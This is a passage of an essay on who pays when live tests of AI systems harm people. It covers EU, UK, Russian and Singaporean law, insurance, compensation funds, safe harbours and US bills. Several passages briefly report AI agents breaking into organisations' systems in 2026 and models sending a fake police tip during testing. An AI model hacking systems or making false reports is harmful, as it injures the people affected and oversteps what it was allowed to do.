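Judith Sindell developed cancer after her mother took DES, a drug for preventing miscarriage, but she could not tell which of many manufacturers had made the pills. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California ruled 4–3 that each manufacturer she sued should pay in proportion to its market share unless it could prove that it had not made the pills.

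This would not help the 1,100 chatbot users, who know whose chatbot they used but not whether it made them ill, whereas Sindell's problem was identifying the company. Market-share liability would suit someone defrauded with a cloned voice if several companies were testing voice models at the time and nobody could tell whose model had produced the recording.

Critics objected that the court had gone too far even for drugs. A law review note, *California Expands Tort Liability Under the Novel "Market Share" Theory*, argued that when the court stopped requiring plaintiffs to identify the company, it also dropped the requirement of causation. The rule requires the plaintiff to sue manufacturers that together hold a substantial share of the market, and the same court later held that one company with 10% was not enough.

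The objection is stronger for AI. Manufacturers made DES to the same formula, so a company's sales were a fair measure of the harm it had done. Voice models differ in their safeguards, but under market-share liability a developer that blocked nearly all cloning of real people would pay as much as a careless competitor of the same size, so it would gain less by being careful.

### What the EU presumptions add

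The Directive keeps the burden of proof on the claimant but lightens it. A claimant who shows that a claim is plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. In the chatbot example, that evidence could include the comparison between the two groups of users. If the company does not comply with the order, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

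Once a claimant has established a defect, the court must presume that the defect caused the harm if the harm is of a kind "typically consistent" with it. All 1,100 users might qualify. The company could try to rebut the presumption by pointing out that each had a 91% chance of falling ill anyway. If the court accepted that argument, every user would lose, as under the ordinary rule. If it insisted on evidence about the individual user, the company might have to pay all 1,100 in full. The Directive does not settle how strong a rebuttal has to be, so courts in different countries may reach opposite results.

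A further presumption applies to claimants who face excessive difficulties because the technology is complex, but they must show that a defect or a causal link is at least "likely". A user who has only the 9% figure cannot show this.

Earlier judgments suggest that courts will accept some indirect proof. The EU's Court of Justice has held that an unusually high failure rate in a group of pacemakers could make each of them defective, without proof that the patient's own device was faulty (Mondaq's *Defective by design*). A victim could argue by analogy that a trial version of an AI system with a high rate of dangerous answers was defective. If that argument succeeded, it would establish the defect but not that the defect caused the harm.

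### Five euros each

Suppose a company tests a shopping assistant on a million people, and a fault makes each of them pay €5 too much, or €5 million in total. Almost nobody will notice, and it makes no sense to sue over €5. If 200 people complain and get their money back, the company pays €1,000 in refunds, so it has little financial reason to spend even €50,000 on preventing the fault.

A collective action can make small claims worth bringing by combining them, but only if enough people are included. Suppose the claims total €5 million and the lawsuit costs €500,000. If people have to sign up and 2% do, their claims add up to €100,000, which is less than the cost of suing. If everyone is included unless they opt out, the claim is for the full €5 million. Even then, many people may never collect their share.

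A 2020 EU directive on representative actions requires every member state to let approved organisations, such as consumer associations, seek compensation for groups of consumers. It covers breaches of listed EU laws, including the AI Act and laws on product liability, data protection and unfair commercial practices. Each country decides whether people have to sign up to be included. German consumers must register, while Dutch law generally includes residents of the Netherlands unless they opt out. The shopping assistant's users would therefore do much better in a Dutch court, if the company had broken one of the listed laws.

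In the UK, opt-out claims for damages are available only for breaches of competition law. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), a campaigner tried to use an older procedure to claim for about four million iPhone users whom Google had allegedly tracked. The Supreme Court stopped the case because each user would have had to prove an individual loss. Other group claims require people to join. A regulator may be more useful, since the Competition and Markets Authority can now order companies that break consumer law to repay their customers.

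In **Russia**, a group can sue in the ordinary courts if at least 20 people have joined by the time it files. A consumer association can also ask a court, on behalf of an unlimited number of consumers, to declare a company's conduct unlawful. That ruling helps with later claims, but each consumer still has to claim compensation separately.

In Singapore, one person can represent a group with a common interest. The members normally have to consent in writing, and the representative must list them in the claim. Finding and signing up enough users would probably cost more than €5 per user.

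The United States is better known for such cases. A Hawaii mother has filed a proposed class action accusing OpenAI of collecting sensitive information from her children without parental consent (Maxwell, *Hawaii Mother Sues OpenAI Over Children's Data*, 2026). In December, parents brought another over Google's AI for classrooms. They call the AI "defective" and want Google to roll it back (KQED, *Berkeley Parent Joins Class Action Lawsuit Against Google Classroom AI*, 2026).

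### When the harm surfaces after the test

Most time limits allow for some delay, but they differ in when they begin and whether there is a final cut-off. The UK entries describe England and Wales.

| Law | Time to sue over an injury | Final cut-off for an injury | Time to sue over a financial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | 3 years from when the victim knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the liable company | 10 years from release or first use, or 25 if the injury was latent | Not covered |
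| Russia | No limit, but a late claimant recovers at most 3 years of past losses | None | 3 years from knowledge, and at most 10 from the violation |
| UK, negligence | 3 years from the injury or from knowledge of it, which a court can extend | None | 6 years from the loss, or 3 from knowledge, and at most 15 from the careless act |
| Singapore, negligence | 3 years from the injury or from knowledge of it | 15 years from the careless act | 6 years from the loss, or 3 from knowledge, and at most 15 from the careless act |

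Suppose a company tests a health chatbot from January to June 2027. Its advice on painkillers slowly damages a user's kidneys, and a doctor discovers the damage and its cause in 2040. If the trial counted as the chatbot's first use, the Directive's ordinary 10-year limit would have expired in January 2037. But the user could not have sued by then because the injury was latent, so the 25-year limit applies, and the user has until 2043, three years after the discovery. An English claimant suing for negligence would also have until 2043 and a Singaporean one until 2042, while a Russian user would have no deadline.

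Under the Directive, a user who discovered the damage earlier could be worse off. If the doctor had found it in March 2036, the user would have had only ten months before the 10-year limit expired. The longer limit is for people who could not sue within the 10 years, and a court might decide that ten months was enough time. UK product liability law has a 10-year limit with no exception for latent injuries, so an English user diagnosed in 2040 would have to prove carelessness.

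Getting evidence may be harder than meeting the deadline. By 2040 the company may have deleted the conversations, since data-protection law generally requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need. The company may also be unable to run the 2027 version of the model. Under the Directive, a court can order the company to disclose only evidence it still has. A trial user who saves their own conversations is therefore in a much better position than one who relies on the developer. Requiring developers to preserve each tested version and its safety records would help more than extending the time limit.

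The developer may also have closed by then. The Directive allows but does not require member states to use compensation funds for victims when nobody liable can pay.

### How much of the work liability can do

Shavell argued in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that liability deters companies poorly when they can escape being sued, which is likely if the harm is widely dispersed, takes years to appear or is hard to attribute. He thought regulation worked better in these cases because it can require precautions before anyone is hurt. Harm from testing general-purpose models can have all three features. Litigation is also slower than AI development, so a court may rule on a version of a chatbot years after the company has withdrawn it.

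A company may change its behaviour even if only some victims can sue. In March 2026, verdicts in New Mexico and California held some social media companies liable for harm to minors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026), although the companies had long argued that nobody could blame them for teenagers' mental illness. A Los Angeles court is now coordinating nearly 3,000 such cases (Daily Journal's *Judge sets two new social media addiction trials for 2027*). Coordinated plaintiffs can share the cost of experts and internal documents, which makes causation easier to prove.

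In the example of the million testers, suppose 30 of the 100 people whom the chatbot made ill had transcripts strong enough to win. The developer would owe €1.65 million instead of €5.5 million. It would then have a financial reason to adopt any precaution that prevented all the illnesses for less than €1.65 million, but not one that cost €3 million. Courts could close this gap by multiplying the damages. In a related proposal, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil suggested in 2024 that American courts use punitive damages to make AI developers pay for risks too large to compensate afterwards. Such awards are much less practical in the four jurisdictions here, because German and Russian law do not provide for punitive damages in such cases, and English and Singaporean courts award them only exceptionally.

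Even multiplied damages need at least one successful claimant. Someone with a psychological injury and a good transcript can succeed, and so can people overcharged €5 in a country with opt-out claims. If a system gives slanted answers to a million voters, probably none of them can, so only a regulator could make the developer check for slanted answers before or during the test.

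## How else could victims of tests be paid?

A victim of a live test usually has to identify the right company, prove a claim against it and hope that it can pay. Each of the main proposals for reform would remove at least one of these obstacles. Most would do more for people with physical injuries than for people who lose money or data.

### Compensation in clinical trials

Researchers give new drugs to people before anyone knows how safe the drugs are, so many countries require the trial's sponsor to arrange compensation in advance. Article 76 of the EU's 2014 Clinical Trials Regulation requires the same kinds of cover for subjects in drug trials as for those in medical device trials, such as insurance or a guarantee. The cover must suit the nature and extent of the risk.

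The EU rule leaves open whether an injured subject must prove fault. In Germany, a subject only has to show that the trial caused the injury, because the Medicinal Products Act requires insurance that pays even if nobody else is liable. The cover must be at least €500,000 for each person who dies or is permanently unable to work.

In the UK, the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry, a trade body, asks sponsors of clinical trials to compensate patients for serious injuries the trial probably caused, without requiring proof of negligence. Under its guidelines, the amount should match what an English court would award. The guidelines are not law, so a patient depends on the sponsor following them unless the trial documents make them part of a contract.

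Even a binding promise is worth little if the sponsor has no money. In 2006 a drug trial at Northwick Park Hospital in London left six healthy volunteers with organ failure. TeGenero, the small German company that developed the drug, became insolvent within months, and its insurance reportedly covered only £2 million.

Legislators could copy this model by requiring companies to insure the people enrolled in their AI tests. The British guidelines exclude compensation when a drug simply fails to work. Legislators would have to change that rule for AI, because a diagnostic AI usually hurts people by failing to work, for example by missing a tumour.

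The model is harder to extend to the cyclist hit by the delivery company's van. A trial sponsor knows how many subjects it has, examines their health beforehand and can promise compensation in the consent form, while the delivery company doesn't know whom its van might hit. However, the British guidelines already cover some people who never enrolled, because they treat a child injured in the womb during the mother's trial as if the child had been a subject. Motor insurers have also priced cover for injuries to strangers for a century. Software tests are harder still, because a company may not know how many outsiders its test could affect or how.

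### A fund that testers pay for

A no-fault fund would collect a levy from every company that runs live tests and pay anyone injured by a test. The victim would not have to prove carelessness or find a defendant who can pay. In 2017, the European Parliament suggested a compensation fund for harm caused by robots, as a supplement to compulsory insurance.

The United States has run a similar scheme for vaccines since 1988. It is funded by a tax on each dose of 75 cents for every disease the dose prevents, and people must apply to the scheme before they can sue a manufacturer. An official table lists injuries and the period after vaccination in which each should appear. If someone develops a listed injury within that period, the scheme presumes that the vaccine caused it unless there is evidence of another cause.

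Suppose companies drive test vehicles 20 million kilometres a year in one country and injure ten passers-by, at an average cost of €100,000. The fund would need €1 million a year plus administration, so the levy would be about 5 cents per kilometre. That is cheap, but a flat levy weakens the incentive to be careful. A company that drives 1 million kilometres would pay about €50,000, almost regardless of how safe its vehicles were. Spending €20,000 to halve its accidents would prevent €25,000 of harm but reduce its own levy by only about €1,250, because all the testers would share the saving. The fund could restore the incentive by charging companies with more accidents a higher rate, or by recovering money from careless ones.

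Funds work less well for illnesses that are common even without the test. In the example of the million chatbot users, if the fund's table listed serious psychological illness, the fund would pay everyone who fell ill, although the chatbot had harmed only one in eleven of them. If the table left the illness out, the chatbot's victims would get nothing unless they each proved their case.

Some funds also replace the right to sue. New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation pays for accidental injuries regardless of fault, and the law bars most claims for damages over them. But the scheme does not cover treatment injuries in clinical trials run mainly for a manufacturer's benefit, and ethics committees expect the manufacturer to offer equivalent cover. A similar exclusion would make sense for commercial AI tests, because taxpayers and other companies have little reason to subsidise them.

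### Compulsory insurance for every test

A government could instead require each company to insure its own tests. Russia does this for its experimental regimes, and Singapore accepts a deposit from vehicle testers who cannot find an insurer. In 2020 the European Parliament asked for compulsory insurance and strict liability for high-risk AI, with liability capped at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage and some other losses. Ahern, an academic, supports compulsory insurance for sandbox participants.

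Insurance alone would not help a cyclist who could not prove carelessness, so combining it with strict liability matters. Alternatively, a law could make the insurer pay whenever the test caused the injury, as the UK does for vehicles it has recognised as self-driving.

Compulsory insurance also gives insurers a veto, because a company cannot legally run a test that none of them will cover. This may be right for a dangerous test, but it would also stop a safe one that insurers did not understand.

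### What insurers cover and exclude

Insurers are most comfortable covering vehicles, because they can compare accident records. In January 2026 the American insurer Lemonade announced that it would charge Tesla owners about half as much per mile when their car's driver-assistance software was driving.

Insurers have been more cautious about other AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. Insurers can use them to stop covering injuries and property damage caused by generative AI under a company's general liability policy. The insurer WR Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for claims against directors and professionals that involve any use of AI. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that WR Berkley, AIG and Great American had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI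 risks, although AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that time.

These exclusions could leave a company uninsured without its managers realising. A firm testing a health chatbot might assume that its general policy covered claims by injured users and discover the exclusion only when one sued.

Specialist AI insurance exists, but it suits established products better than experiments. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began selling a policy through the Lloyd's insurance market that pays for losses when an AI tool performs worse than the insurer expected at the start. A system in its first live test may have no track record on which to base that expectation. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a San Francisco start-up, audits AI agents against its own safety standard before insuring them. This approach could work for a test, and it would give the developer a financial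 reason to fix the faults the auditors found.

The largest developers need more insurance than the market seems willing to sell. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources disputed that figure. It also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had considered using investors' money to settle claims. Insurers fear having to pay many claims at once. A faulty van injures one person at a time, but a fault in a widely used model could harm thousands of customers on the same day, and their insurers could not offset those losses with low claims elsewhere.

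### Safe harbours

A safe harbour reduces liability for developers who meet certain conditions, such as testing to a set standard or publishing safety information. Supporters expect developers to look harder for faults if finding them cannot lead to ruinous liability. But some victims lose claims they would otherwise have had.

The narrowest version only moves liability to somebody else. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in 2025, would protect developers from lawsuits over errors when a professional, such as a doctor, uses their AI to serve a client. The developer would first have to publish the model's specifications and known limits. The patient could still sue the doctor. California's SB 813, as first drafted, would have given developers a defence to injury claims if an approved private body had certified their model.

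An Illinois bill supported by OpenAI, SB 3444, goes further for very large accidents. According to Fortune (2026), developers of the most advanced models would not be liable for the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or for more than $1 billion of property damage. According to *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026), the protection applies only if the developer has published safety and transparency reports and did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly, so it could still cover a developer that was merely careless.

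This creates an odd threshold. A careless test that seriously injured 90 people could cost a developer hundreds of millions of dollars, while one that injured 110 might cost it nothing. Anthropic opposes the bill, which one of its executives called a "get-out-of-jail-free card".

The bill covers models that took more than 10^26 computational operations or $100 million of computing to train. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* points out that a developer would not need a new safety protocol for a model if the developer did not "reasonably foresee any material difference" from one it had already evaluated. Companies often test this kind of incremental update live, and OpenAI did not foresee how its 2025 update to GPT-4o would behave.

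### Do AI companies want an exemption?

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a congressional committee on 15 September 2026 that AI labs were asking for a liability exemption and that Congress should refuse. He argued that the best way to guarantee safety is to hold the labs liable for what they build. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reports that a week later he was still insisting that the government would not become a "liability shield" for the labs.

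Bessent's description fits OpenAI's support for the Illinois bill better than Anthropic's recent request. Bracken (2026), in *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" while companies agreed on voluntary standards. Competitors who agree to slow down together risk breaking antitrust law, so he seems to have been asking for protection from antitrust claims, which would not obviously affect someone injured in a test.

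The Trump administration also uses liability as a reason not to regulate. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules. Their argument depends on existing law giving victims a good claim, and the organisations whose systems AI agents entered in 2026 may not have one. In October, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to police during testing, a White House task force told developers to "remedy any and all harm". But the task force did not specify any penalty, and its statement does not give victims the right to sue.

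### Punitive damages for near misses

Some AI risks are so large that no company or insurer could pay for the harm if the worst happened. The prospect of owing a trillion euros deters a company no more than the prospect of owing everything it has. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel Weil therefore suggests making the developer pay earlier, through punitive damages in a smaller case that it can afford.

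Suppose a developer tests an AI agent that has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a €1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is €10 million, which the developer currently ignores. The test also has a 10% chance of causing a €1 million accident that reveals the same underlying failure. If a court would add €100 million of punitive damages to the €1 million of compensation, then before the test the developer would expect to pay €10 million in punitive damages (10% of €100 million). That would give it a reason to spend up to €10 million on preventing the disaster.

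The developer might try to prevent the small accident that reveals the risk, rather than reduce the risk of disaster. Commenters on Weil's online summary, *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, raised this objection, and he accepts that the danger is real. He would base the award on how closely the accident and the disaster are linked, so that the developer does not gain by hiding the warning signs. The table shows the effect of a filter that makes the small accident ten times rarer but leaves the risk of disaster unchanged.

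| Situation | Chance of the small accident | Punitive damages | Expected cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 10% | €100 million | €10 million |
| Filter, same award | 1% | €100 million | €1 million |
| Filter, recalculated award | 1% | €1 billion | €10 million |

Recalculating the award removes the incentive to hide the problem, but few companies could pay €1 billion. This helps explain why Weil combines punitive damages with strict liability and with insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. His framework is described in an advertisement for a talk he gave in February (Harvard College, 2026).

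The US Constitution is a further obstacle. In *State Farm v Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful, and the award in the example is 100 times the compensation. In *Philip Morris v Williams* (2007), the Court barred juries from punishing a company directly for harm to people outside the lawsuit. Weil could reply that he wants to charge for a risk, not punish past harm to others, but courts would have to accept this new purpose for punitive damages. American courts also usually require malice or recklessness for punitive damages.

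The estimates may be a worse problem than the law. Nobody can measure a 1 in 100,000 chance of a disaster that has never happened. If an expert thought the chance was 1 in 10,000, the award in the example would rise from €100 million to €1 billion. Two juries that heard different experts could award very different amounts for the same accident.

Weil himself accepts two other limits in a post for LawAI, a think tank on law and AI. Some disasters may happen without a smaller accident first. A developer that releases a more powerful model may also push its rivals to move faster and take less care, and a court could not sensibly hold it liable for what they did. In a separate commentary for LawAI, he agrees that current tort law deters very large harms poorly but argues that courts could adapt it.

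The proposal would compensate victims haphazardly. Someone hurt in an accident that revealed a larger risk could receive far more than their loss, while someone hurt in an accident unconnected to any larger risk would receive only ordinary damages, and only if they could prove a claim.

### Bills in the US Congress

Several bills would make it easier to sue developers, but they differ in what the plaintiff would have to prove. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products, according to Hawley's office. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act* defines "developer" to include someone who designs a system for their own commercial use. A company that built and tested its own van would therefore seem to be covered, even if it had never supplied the van to anyone.

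After the 2026 intrusions, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would create criminal and civil liability for hacking by AI agents (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). Hawley said it would make companies liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). Under that standard, Hugging Face would no longer have to show that OpenAI meant its agents to break in, but it would have to prove more than ordinary carelessness.

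Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would be more generous to victims. It would hold developers responsible for harm caused by their agents even if the developers had taken reasonable care, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that it would make lawsuits by third parties easier. Hugging Face could rely on the act without proving anything about OpenAI's precautions, if the final text covered the cost of investigating an intrusion. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, also urged senators at a hearing to adopt strict liability for developers. Republicans at the hearing worried more about falling behind China.

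Another group of senators has discussed a duty of care for AI developers. The commerce secretary would enforce it by asking developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026)). This could prevent accidents, but victims would get no money from a duty that only the government enforces. According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), the draft would also override state AI laws. If that included section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, developers could once again argue in court that they aren't liable because the AI acted autonomously.

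The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and are preparing bills for January on independent testing and company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). President Trump has resisted new AI rules and could veto the bills, but vetoing one that covers only liability would be awkward after his Treasury secretary argued that liability is the best guarantee of safety.

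### The argument in Brussels

Some members of the European Parliament want to replace the AI Liability Directive that the Commission withdrew in 2025. In an interview in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, names Kim van Sparrentak, Brando Benifei and Axel Voss among those who see gaps in the law. They argue that people and businesses in Europe lack full protection when large companies run experiments that can cause harm. The three belong to different political groups. Voss, a conservative, drafted the Parliament's 2020 request for strict liability and compulsory insurance.

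The Commission's Henna Virkkunen has repeatedly said that the AI Act is enough to address the risks of autonomous agents. That may be true of prevention, but the Act leaves compensation to other laws. If a model enters a European company's systems during a test, the company cannot claim under the new Product Liability Directive either.

The members who want a new law cannot introduce one themselves. The Parliament can ask the Commission for a proposal, but the Commission may refuse if it gives its reasons. A European liability law for AI tests therefore depends on persuading the Commission, which withdrew its last proposal.
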